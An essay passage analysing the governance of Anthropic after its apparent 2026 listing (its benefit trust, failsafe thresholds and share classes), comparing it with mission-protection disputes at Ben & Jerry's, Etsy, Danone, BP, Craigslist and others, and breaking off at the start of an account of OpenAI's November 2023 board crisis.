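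The trust gained its power in stages, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The trust could elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Investors from the Series C round onward received a board seat of their own.

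The trustees are not fully independent of Anthropic. Its board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for information, which it may withhold to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable effort. The company can sue trustees who neglect their purpose, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, but members of the public can't, even though the trust exists largely for their benefit.

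The trust's membership has also changed. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend. By October 2026, the only original trustee left was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Lichtenberg lists the other three as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. None of the four is best known for AI safety work, which supports Mowshowitz's description of the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". They could ask experts for advice, but they might struggle to tell when Anthropic's own experts were playing down a flaw.

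### A failsafe with hidden thresholds

The 2023 rules allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees could instead agree on a change with the directors. The third way, which Anthropic called a failsafe, let a large enough supermajority of stockholders make changes without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power.

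Anthropic said it needed the failsafe because the trust was an experiment and few designs work the first time. Its lawyers gave another reason, that the failsafe "safeguards the interests of stockholders". The lawyers' reason describes the mechanism better, because stockholders have a financial motive to correct a trust that costs them too much, but much less motive to correct one that uses its power too little.

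Anthropic did not announce the percentages, and critics pointed out that nobody could judge the failsafe without them. A 60% threshold would let a few large investors remove the trust, while a 95% threshold would make the failsafe almost impossible to use. Some feared that Amazon and Google might soon own enough of the company to use the failsafe, or that a hostile investor might buy up shares, remove the trust and sell at a profit.

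According to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, from about November 2025 an amendment that changed the trust needed either 85% of the voting power or an alternative route that required 75% of the founders' voting stock. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, the founding document the company files with the state of Delaware, also required three-quarters of the board to agree, which means four directors on a board of five. Once the trust elected three of the five, at least two of the directors it chose would have had to vote for the change.

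These rules made the fear about Amazon and Google look exaggerated, because the companies' non-voting shares gave them no part of the 85%. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (October 7, 2026), the pseudonymous writer loops found no clause in the latest charter that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. The writer inferred that any such failsafe must be in the agreement that governs the trust, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict whom the trust could appoint.

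The inference is plausible. In Delaware, a board must normally propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it, so directors elected by the trust could prevent a vote on an amendment the trust opposed. A failsafe that works against the trust's wishes therefore has to bypass the board.

### Five classes of stock

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The next month, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir, a data analysis company, has a similar special share for its three founders.

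Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed on October 26, set out five classes of common stock. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) describes how the company kept all five when it listed in November.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of the general vote | Other powers | Share of profits and sale value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% in total, at one vote a share | None | Yes |
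| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Usually turns into Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% | None | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

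The general vote covers almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. The trust and the founders can therefore elect the whole board between them, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. Investors no longer have a board seat they can fill themselves, which Anthropic had presented in 2023 as a way to represent them "into the future".

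Anthropic's Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes, however much stock the company issues. Most dual-class companies instead give founders several votes a share, so founders lose their majority if they sell enough stock. According to Lichtenberg, an Anthropic founder can give away 98% of their other shares and still have a say in how the founders' company votes. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80% of them.

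The pledge will reduce how much money the founders lose from a safety delay. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion and a delay lowers its value by $3 billion, each founder loses about $40 million now, but would lose about $8 million after the gifts. Like anyone who controls a company while owning little of it, they will then find it easier to act on their own judgment, whether careful or reckless, though they may still care about the loss to the charities that receive the shares.

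Two events can weaken the founders' control. If no majority of them agrees on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The table shows what happens to a proposal in the general vote, assuming everyone votes.

| How the founders use Class F | Result if 80% of Class A votes are in favor | Result if 10% of Class A votes are in favor |
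|---|---|---|
| Against the proposal | Fails with 39.9% | Fails with 5% |
| For the proposal | Passes with 90% | Passes with 55.1% |
| They can't agree | Passes with 80% | Fails with 10% |
| The share has disappeared | Passes with 80% | Fails with 10% |

Investors' votes could therefore matter a great deal if the founders quarrel, which is also when a safety commitment is most likely to be in doubt. Those votes will matter more if most of the founders leave. By then there may be more voting shares, because Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares gain votes when other investors buy them. The trust would still elect most of the board, since its Class T shares do not expire.

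In a passage of its filing that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic tells investors that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote, whichever side they take. On the cover page, it calls its governance structure "novel" and explains that the board must balance stockholders' "pecuniary interests" with the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though Mowshowitz notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly.

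Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some of the exchange's requirements, including that a majority of directors be independent. The trust would have to ensure that independence by choosing independent directors itself.

### Three disputes

On the day the shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when profit and safety conflict. The answer depends on which party wants which outcome.

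**Public shareholders want a safety rule dropped.** Suppose an Anthropic rule requires the six-month delay, and 80% of the Class A votes favor a resolution to scrap it. If the founders vote against the resolution, it gets 39.9% of all votes and fails. Even if it passed, it would probably be only advisory, because in Delaware the board runs the company. The shareholders also couldn't replace the board, since they can't elect any director against the founders' wishes.

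A takeover would be no easier, because a bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote. A merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the stockholders, so the trust's directors and the founders could each block it. This protects strongly against the amoral drift Hart and Zingales describe, as long as either group wants to resist. Unhappy shareholders can still sell their stock or, if they own $2 million worth, sue the directors for failing to balance interests, though they would very probably lose.

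If the founders themselves want to drop the rule, public shareholders who value safety are just as powerless. Only the directors elected by the trust could stop the founders.

The trustees can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. The filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. If they want him replaced, they have to persuade the directors they elected, and can replace any who refuse. Those directors can then dismiss him if they have a majority of the board.

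Anthropic's share classes and trust did not divide control in early October 2026. The board had seven seats, four of which loops counts as the trust's, but one of those four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust had chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, businessman Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. A three-to-three vote would not have removed Amodei. The charter let him break ties on most other questions, so the empty seat gave him the last word on those whenever the trust's three directors opposed the other three.

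The trustees could have fixed this by filling the seat, and if they had wanted a confrontation, they would surely have done so first. They left it empty for five months, which suggests they didn't expect one. If Amodei were dismissed as chief executive, the founders could still elect him to one of the other board seats, and his allies would hold most of the general vote.

If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, the employees' Class E stock matters because the founders need its votes as well as their own. Staff who cared about safety could refuse to help them, while staff who wanted an early launch or trusted Amodei could supply the votes to defeat the trustees. OpenAI's employees had no such vote in 2023, but they got their chief executive back by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could achieve the same thing by voting, without putting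 their jobs at risk.

If an override depends on the general vote, outside investors can no longer use the old failsafe alone. If the earlier charter's 85% threshold still applied, an override would need the founders' 50.1% of the vote plus about 70% of the Class A votes, which would supply the other 34.9 percentage points. Without the founders, even unanimous investors would fall far short. The founders' influence over the trust is less new, since the earlier charter already gave them a route through their own stock. The main change is that the founders can now stop outside investors from dismissing the trust.

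Investors who lose money from a safety delay can no longer organize a vote against the trustees who insisted on it. But the trustees still have to worry about the founders and employees, who also have large financial stakes and work together every day.

### The listing and the suppliers

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which was above the $70 to $78 a share Anthropic first proposed. The offering totaled $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and existing holders received the rest.

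Seven companies that make chips or run data centers bought another $26 billion of stock, all in Class N shares, at the same price in a private sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) puts Anthropic's net proceeds from the two sales at about $117 billion. Added to the $131 billion that Mowshowitz had counted in October, this gave Anthropic nearly $250 billion, so no single investor can easily threaten to leave it short of cash.

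Amazon did not join the private sale, but it remained the largest outside shareholder, with Google close behind. Their combined 28% stake was worth more than $300 billion at the offer price. Lichtenberg notes that the two companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with them. A six-month delay that cost Anthropic's owners $3 billion would cost Amazon and Google about $840 million as shareholders. They would also be unable to sell a new model to their cloud customers during the delay, and demand for their chips might fall, though their own AI might gain customers. It is therefore unclear whether they would oppose a delay. A supplier that hoped to benefit from one might also be an unreliable judge of whether it was necessary.

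Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered to lend it money to pay for that equipment, and in November bought about $1 billion of its stock. The stock carries no vote. But Rijo's report on the filing's exhibits put the proposed financing at $42 billion, so Broadcom's rights as a lender, which the share classes don't show, could matter far more than its shareholding.

Google's purchase shows how a company can reduce the leverage that conditional funding gives an investor. Before the listing, Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion if Anthropic met certain conditions. It bought about $10 billion of stock in November, and the remaining offer fell to $10 billion. Google can no longer withhold the half it has paid if a safety delay causes Anthropic to miss a target.

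Anthropic also placed about 847 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company and worth about $70 billion at $83 a share, in its own Public Benefit Fund. Like OpenAI's nonprofit, the fund loses money when a delay lowers the company's value. Here it would bear about $150 million of the $3 billion loss. But OpenAI's nonprofit elects the whole board, while the fund's shares have no vote, so the fund has no direct way to press for an earlier launch even if it needs the money.

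### Could the guardians do too little, or too much?

In an analysis of Anthropic and OpenAI published in May 2026, six months before the listing, Fried and Reiter call mission guardians "agents without principals", because nobody can dismiss them for neglecting the mission or pay them a bonus for serving it. A company can't measure benefit to humanity the way it measures profit, so it can't tie managers' pay to that benefit in the same way.

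Critics usually conclude that guardians will do too little, because they know the company needs investors, suppliers, founders and staff who own stock, and so give way to them. The law professor Roberto Tallarita took this view of OpenAI in 2023, writing that "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" when a company needs large sums of cash (quoted in Fried and Reiter). His argument applies to Anthropic too. The trust changes who elects the directors, but they still have to fund some $800 billion of computing power.

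Fried and Reiter accept this criticism but also point out the opposite danger, that guardians who answer to nobody may act rashly. Suppose the trustees force a six-month delay over a flaw that turns out to be harmless. Investors lose $3 billion, customers move to a less careful lab, and some of Anthropic's best safety researchers follow them. By their own standards, the trustees would have made AI more dangerous. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble".

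They give two examples. At the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, independent directors started a political dispute that harmed its parent company, Unilever, and ended in the opposite of what the directors wanted. At OpenAI, the directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and nearly destroyed the company, and most of them then lost their seats. Several of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors.

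The OpenAI example supports the usual criticism at least as well. Its directors had every legal power they needed and still lost within days, because staff and investors could leave. If the directors had been harder to pressure, Altman would have stayed dismissed, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have become safer or collapsed. The researchers might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter caution that two failures don't prove that such guardians always fail, but two cases are also too few to show which failure is more likely.

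Their paper treats Anthropic's failsafe, which they call a kill switch, as a compromise. Trustees who know that a supermajority of investors can dismiss them will hesitate to do anything reckless, but they will also hesitate to take costly steps that are necessary. Anthropic originally assumed that this compromise would become less worthwhile over time. As AI grew more powerful, the company's mistakes would do more harm and the trust would need fewer corrections, so the failsafe should become harder to use.

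Overriding the trust has become much harder for outside investors because of the founders' new share. Fried and Reiter predicted that few companies would deliberately install guardians whom investors can't remove. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, Anthropic did so within six months, and investors paid more than its initial asking price. They may have relied on the seven founders to restrain the trust, since the founders together owned about $140 billion of the same stock. But the founders will protect investors this way only while the two groups want roughly the same things. The founders also resemble guardians, because outside investors can't remove them and they may put the mission first. The trust can restrain the founders through the directors it elects, but the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they agree to do so.

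## When have owners made companies outside AI drop their commitments?

No serious dispute has yet tested Anthropic's new share classes, but companies in other industries have relied on similar protections for decades. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has tried an unusual number of them. It chose its first public investors, gave its founders extra votes, and later had a board its owner could not dismiss.

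### The sale of Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Burlington, Vermont, in 1978. In 1984 they raised $750,000 for a factory by selling shares only to Vermont residents. They wanted less wealthy neighbors to be able to invest, and they thought venture capital would be a greater threat to their control, according to *Social Mission Impossible* (Pirsos, 2024). Cohen kept 50% of the stock and Greenfield 10%. The company gave 7.5% of its pretax profits to a charitable foundation, promised its workers livable wages and opposed the use of a growth hormone in dairy cows.

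The shares later traded on Nasdaq, where anyone could buy them, but a dual-class structure kept the founders in control. Class B shares carried ten votes each, and the company's foundation held special stock with its own vote on some mergers. Vermont law also helped, because from 1998 it let the directors of a listed company consider employees, suppliers and the community, and conclude that staying independent was best for everyone, as Fried and Reiter note.

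By 1999 Ben & Jerry's share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak. Dreyer's, another ice cream company, made an offer. Cohen and a group of investors offered $38 a share to take Ben & Jerry's private. Unilever, a consumer goods company, offered $43.60, nearly 25% above the last closing price. The Seattle Times' *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out* (2000) reported that neither founder favored the sale but that shareholders were pressing for it. The board accepted Unilever's offer in April 2000. According to Just Food, any Class B shares not sold to Unilever became ordinary Class A shares, so the extra votes disappeared with the sale.

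Greenfield believed that the board had no choice. "We were a public company," he said, as quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, and he thought the directors' first responsibility was to the shareholders. The law professors Antony Page and Robert Katz disagree, arguing in *Freezing out Ben & Jerry's* that the company had impressive defenses against a takeover and that the board declined to test them. *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012) adds that these defenses would almost certainly have worked.

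Nobody can check that prediction, and directors who turned down $43.60 a share would have risked a lawsuit. But if Page and Katz are right, the founders' votes failed because the people who could have used them thought they weren't allowed to. Hart and Zingales describe the same mistaken belief among directors today. An AI lab's founders could share it, especially if a lawyer warns them about personal liability.

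### A board that the owner could not dismiss

Unusually, Unilever agreed that Ben & Jerry's would keep its own board of 11 directors and that Unilever would fill only two of the seats. The other nine would choose their own successors, and only a majority of those nine could remove one of them. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity.

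Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all the staff reported. Van den Hoek points out that the merger agreement allowed the social mission to evolve but included no guidelines for settling conflicts about it.

Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever kept their conflicts private for about two decades. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say they objected that this would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever kept the factory open. If their objection was the reason, the directors changed an owner's decision about money. But this is only one side's account, and Unilever may have had other reasons.

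### The dispute over sales in Israel

The Israeli businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under license since the late 1980s, including in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Around 2014, campaigners began pressing the board to end those sales. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that selling there was inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022.

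The announcement also said that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that statement against the board's wishes, and the directors told NBC News that it did not reflect their position. They accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement.

The directors said the decision fell under their responsibility for the mission and the brand. Unilever relied on its own authority over finance and operations, and later described the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, as "recklessly" focused on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Fried and Reiter largely take Unilever's side. They argue that the historical mission concerned matters such as sustainable farming and philanthropy, and that the company's articles required it to be nonpartisan. They add that Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of their location, so leaving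 the West Bank meant leaving Israel too.

The directors also had some support in the documents. The mission statement that van den Hoek quotes included a promise to "eliminate injustices" in international communities and to support nonviolent ways to achieve peace. The documents were vague enough for both sides to believe they were keeping the 2000 agreement. Fried discloses in his paper that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

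Unilever's investors reacted quickly. US state pension funds sold almost $1 billion of its securities, according to Gioino, which was less than 1% of a company worth about $150 billion. Nelson Peltz, whose fund Trian buys into struggling companies and presses for changes, was building a stake in Unilever. He met its chief executive, Alan Jope, in late 2021 and advised him to end the boycott.

The Ben & Jerry's announcement can account for only part of Unilever's loss in market value, and it is hard to say how much. Fried and Reiter put the initial fall at almost $10 billion, and Gioino reports a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the announcement, as rising commodity prices cut into its margins. In January 2022 investors also reacted badly to its failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug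 company GSK.

Unilever could make contracts without the directors, though it couldn't dismiss them. In June 2022 it settled a lawsuit that Zinger had brought by giving him the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the West Bank, including the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. Zinger had been a licensee who had been given 18 months' notice, but as the owner he could sell the ice cream there indefinitely.

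The directors sued within days. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million each to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's approval. In 2023 it also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The directors failed to stop the sales but obtained promises worth at least $25 million. Unilever then refused to approve the first two groups that Mittal chose, both of which supported boycotts of Israel, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable.

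### How the owner regained control of the board

The directors sued again in November 2024. They accused Unilever of blocking statements about the war in Gaza and, later, criticism of Donald Trump. They also said it had forced out the chief executive, David Stever, in 2025 for supporting the company's activism. Unilever denied censorship and said Stever had resigned voluntarily.

Money was another source of pressure. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation received about $5 million a year from the company. In June 2025 Unilever stopped the payments, saying that the foundation's trustees were resisting an audit. Greenfield left the company in protest that September, after 47 years.

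Unilever was by then moving its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which listed its shares in December 2025. Fried and Reiter suggest that Unilever may have wanted to escape the directors. Unilever also had commercial reasons for the split, since frozen food needs its own supply chain and ice cream had been growing slowly.

Magnum then got around the rule that only the independent directors could remove one another by changing who was eligible to serve. A new nine-year limit, which counted years already served, disqualified Mittal and two other directors. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the three remaining independent directors resigned in January 2026 rather than sign. Only the two directors appointed by the owner were left. Van den Hoek had judged the right to choose directors surprisingly robust in 2025, before this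 happened.

The departed directors challenged the new rules in court. In August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He found that the merger agreement gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors had therefore spent 25 years with a power that they could not fully defend in court. They may still challenge the eligibility rules, and the claims over missed payments continue.

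Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and said it intended to replace the foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had added the directors improperly. A spokesperson answered that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's "the right governance as per the merger agreement".

Magnum gives a different reason for its quarrel with Mittal. In a court filing that September, it accused her of abusive and discriminatory behavior, of appointing friends to the board, and of steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer replied that Magnum was trying to intimidate her because her defense of Palestinian rights had displeased Peltz, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Trian, which owns about 3.7% of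 Magnum, declined to comment. No court has ruled on whether Magnum's accusations are true. If they are, the case is also an example of guardians who served themselves while nobody outside the board could replace them.

The two sides also disagree about what remains of the mission. Cohen says Magnum is destroying the Ben & Jerry's brand by stopping it from criticizing Trump, while Magnum calls the brand a "bold voice for social justice", according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026). Harvey's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (2026) reported that Magnum said in July it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation. By December the foundation was planning to close at the end of the year because of the funding cut, an account Magnum disputes.

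Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, reports that Ben & Jerry's still supports refugees in Britain and that its sales grew by 9% in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the mission has clearly survived, but the company has lost, at least for now, a group of people who could oppose its owner and keep their seats.

The bylaw change may be the most useful part of the story for AI labs, because it shows that guardians need protection from new rules about who may serve as well as from dismissal. Anthropic's pre-listing charter addressed a related danger by barring the company from changing the number of directors without the trust's consent, unless the trust elected at least half of any added directors.

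### Activist investors at Etsy, Danone and BP

Most companies with a social commitment have no one appointed to guard it. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had been a certified B Corp since 2012, which meant that the nonprofit B Lab had checked its social and environmental record. When Etsy went public in 2015, it sold ordinary shares with one vote each.

By the spring of 2017 Etsy's shares were well below their offer price of $16. In May the hedge fund Black-and-White Capital, which owned about 2% of the company, publicly demanded lower costs and a review that might lead to a sale. On the same day, Etsy reported a loss, announced 80 job cuts and replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson. Two larger investment firms, TPG and Dragoneer, soon disclosed a combined stake of about 8%. More cuts in June brought the total to more than a fifth of the staff.

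B Lab required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to stay certified. In November 2017 Etsy decided not to convert, and its certification lapsed. The investors' campaign probably made that decision easier but may not have caused it. Converting required approval from holders of two-thirds of the shares, and listed companies had almost no experience with it. The board must also have planned Dickerson's replacement before the fund made its campaign public, though the fund may have pressed for it privately.

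At Danone's annual meeting in June 2020, shareholders of the French yogurt and bottled water maker voted to make it a mission company, with more than 99% of votes cast in favor. Under French law, a mission company has social goals in its articles of association and a committee to monitor them. Nine months after the vote, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change.

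Two investment firms had campaigned against Emmanuel Faber, Danone's chief executive. Artisan Partners owned about 3% of Danone and Bluebell Capital much less, so they had to persuade others rather than outvote them. Danone's share price had dropped by about a quarter in 2020, when the pandemic closed the restaurants that sold its bottled water, and rivals such as Nestlé had done better. Faber had also fallen out with some of his own directors. Bluebell complained that he had not struck the right balance between sustainability and returns, but neither firm made Danone give up its legal status as a mission company, which it still has. The commitment stayed in Danone's articles, but they did not protect the job of Faber, the person most determined to carry it out.

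In 2020 the oil company BP set a public target of cutting its oil and gas production by 40% within a decade. In 2022 shareholders backed its climate plan with about 88% of the votes cast, though the vote was only advisory. In early February 2025, news broke that Elliott Management, a hedge fund known for forcing changes at large companies, had built up a stake in BP, later reported to be about 5%. Less than three weeks after the news broke, BP dropped the target, raised its planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year, and cut more than $5 billion a year from its plans for cleaner energy.

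BP had started to retreat two years earlier, when it reduced the target from 40% to 25%, so the timing alone doesn't show that Elliott was responsible. Reuters reported in October 2024 that the company had decided to abandon the target. Profits were falling, and BP's shares had done worse than those of its main rivals. Shell had also weakened one of its climate targets in 2024. Elliott may have made BP's retreat faster or larger, but some retreat would very probably have happened without it.

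### Craigslist and the limits of an ordinary company

A minority stockholder can also challenge a commitment in court. The classified advertising website Craigslist charged for very few of its ads, and its two main owners, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, had little interest in making more money. Together they held about 72% of the stock. The auction site eBay bought the other 28% in 2004 and launched a competing service in the United States in 2007.

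Newmark and Buckmaster responded in 2008 with three defenses. They staggered the terms of the three directors, so that stockholders would elect only one each year and eBay could no longer be sure of a seat. They adopted a poison pill, which would have made it very expensive for eBay to buy more shares or to sell its whole stake to one buyer. They also offered stockholders one new share for every five they held if they gave Craigslist the first right to buy their stock. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted the offer but eBay did not, which reduced eBay's stake to just under 25%.

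In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court canceled the poison pill and the new shares but let the staggered terms stand. The two men had argued that they were protecting Craigslist's culture of public service from a future owner. The judge, William Chandler, held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company could not use a poison pill to defend a policy of not seeking value for stockholders.

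Even so, Craigslist did not have to start charging for more advertisements. Its owners still had far more votes than eBay, which sold its shares back to the company in 2015. The ruling limited what directors could do for a mission at a stockholder's expense, but the owners' majority let them keep the mission. A lab that is a PBC has a better legal argument than Craigslist had, but few AI founders could keep 72% of the stock in a company that needs so much capital.

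### Foundations and trusts that kept control

Foundations control several large companies that have outside investors, and some of these arrangements have lasted for generations. Fried and Reiter argue that these cases are weak evidence about AI labs, because the foundations fund their missions from the companies' profits and so seldom have a reason to give up profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, may have to stop a profitable product to carry out its mission.

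The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the shares in Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, but has about 77% of the votes. The foundation aims to give the company a stable basis for its business and research, and to support medical research, hospitals, and scientific and social causes. The first aim protects the company from takeovers, and the others depend on the company's dividends.

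When the company did badly, the foundation behaved much like an impatient investor. By October 2025 the shares had lost well over half their value since 2024, and the foundation wanted a faster and more thorough change of directors than the board did. The chairman, Helge Lund, left along with the six other independent directors, and the foundation's chairman replaced him. Lund had recently faced shareholder opposition as chairman of BP too, where about a quarter of the votes went against him in April 2025, after he had announced that he would leave.

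The chocolate maker Hershey is a less clear example. A charitable trust that supports a school for children from poor families holds about 80% of the votes. The trustees must keep the school funded, and Hershey's directors must put stockholders first, so Fried and Reiter see little room for conflict with investors.

In 2002, however, the trustees tried to sell the company, partly because the school's wealth depended heavily on one stock. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion. People in Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs and protested. The state's attorney general obtained a court order to halt the sale, and the trustees then rejected the offer by ten votes to seven, so other stockholders lost the chance to sell at a high price.

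A trust's interests can match those of investors and still conflict seriously with the public's. Hershey stayed independent because a state official intervened, which is also how OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of its company in 2025. In both cases, elected politicians held the legal power to protect the public interest, and their successors may see the matter differently.

Patagonia and Bosch have avoided the conflict by having no outside investors. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company, gave all its voting shares to a trust that guards the company's purpose. It gave all the non-voting shares, about 98% of the total, to a nonprofit that fights climate change and protects nature. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the equity but has no votes. A separate trust has 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants have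 the rest.

Both companies use non-voting shares, as Anthropic does, but they gave the shares to charities, while Amazon and Google bought Anthropic's because they expected a profit. A company without investors can still face financial pressure. Bosch announced about 13,000 job cuts in September 2025 because its car parts business was struggling against cheaper competitors. A lab with the same ownership would still lose customers during a six-month delay, and without shares to sell, it would have to pay for its computers from profits, loans or gifts.

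### Comparing the cases

| Company | Commitment | Protection | Lever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's, 2000 | Social mission as an independent company | Shares first sold only to Vermonters; extra votes for founders | Takeover bid | The board sold without testing its defenses |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2021–2022 | End sales in the West Bank | Board that chose its own members | Owner's control of contracts and trademarks | The sales became permanent |
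| Ben & Jerry's, 2025–2026 | Independent control of the mission | The same board | New eligibility rules | Six directors left; part of their lawsuit continues |
| Etsy, 2017 | B Corp standards | A certificate | Activist investors and a new chief executive | The certificate lapsed |
| Danone, 2021 | Social goals | Mission company status | Activist investors and the board | The chief executive lost his job; the goals stayed |
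| BP, 2025 | Lower oil and gas production | Advisory vote | Activist investor | BP dropped a target it had already weakened |
| Craigslist, 2008–2015 | Mostly free service | Majority ownership and a poison pill | Minority stockholder's lawsuit | The court canceled the pill; the service continued |
| Hershey, 2002 | Income for a school; the town also wanted to keep its jobs | Trust with most of the votes | The trust's own plan to sell | The state stopped the sale |
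| Novo Nordisk, 2025 | Stable ownership and money for research | Foundation with most of the votes | None used against the foundation | The foundation replaced the board |
| Patagonia and Bosch | Money for public causes | No outside investors | None | The structures have held |

Owners seldom ended a commitment by voting. Unilever and Magnum used contracts and bylaws, and the activist funds owned between less than 1% and about 8% of their target companies. When the funds succeeded, it was because directors and other stockholders already had doubts. Selling these funds non-voting shares would have reduced their influence only slightly.

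These cases are not a fair sample, because lawsuits and boardroom fights produce court records and newspaper articles, while an owner who quietly keeps a promise produces neither. Fried and Reiter know about the Waterbury factory from a complaint that the directors filed 14 years later, after the relationship had broken down. Many such disputes at other companies may have ended well and stayed private, so nobody can use the table to estimate how often commitments fail.

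Most of the campaigns also followed poor results. The share prices of Ben & Jerry's, Etsy, Danone and BP had all fallen or lagged behind rivals' before investors demanded changes. The commitment may have caused the poor results at some of these companies, while at others investors may have blamed it for bad management or bad luck. Activist funds look for struggling companies, so their campaigns are weak evidence of what investors will tolerate at a company that is doing well.

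## Have investors without votes changed safety decisions at AI labs?

The funds that pressed Etsy, Danone and BP could vote. Most of the money invested in OpenAI and Anthropic came with no votes or too few to matter, so those investors have had to rely on other forms of pressure. Three episodes since 2023 show how much influence they had: OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman, Anthropic's retreat from a promise to pause development, and its dispute with the Pentagon. Investors clearly got what they wanted only in the first, and they needed the help of OpenAI's staff.

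### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had a large stake but no board seat, and it heard the news only shortly before the public did. No investor could vote the directors out, because the directors chose their own successors.

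| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 17 | The board dismisses Altman and removes Greg Brockman as its chairman. Brockman resigns from the company. |
| November 18–19 | Investors and senior managers press for Altman's return. Talks fail, and the board names Emmett Shear interim chief executive. |
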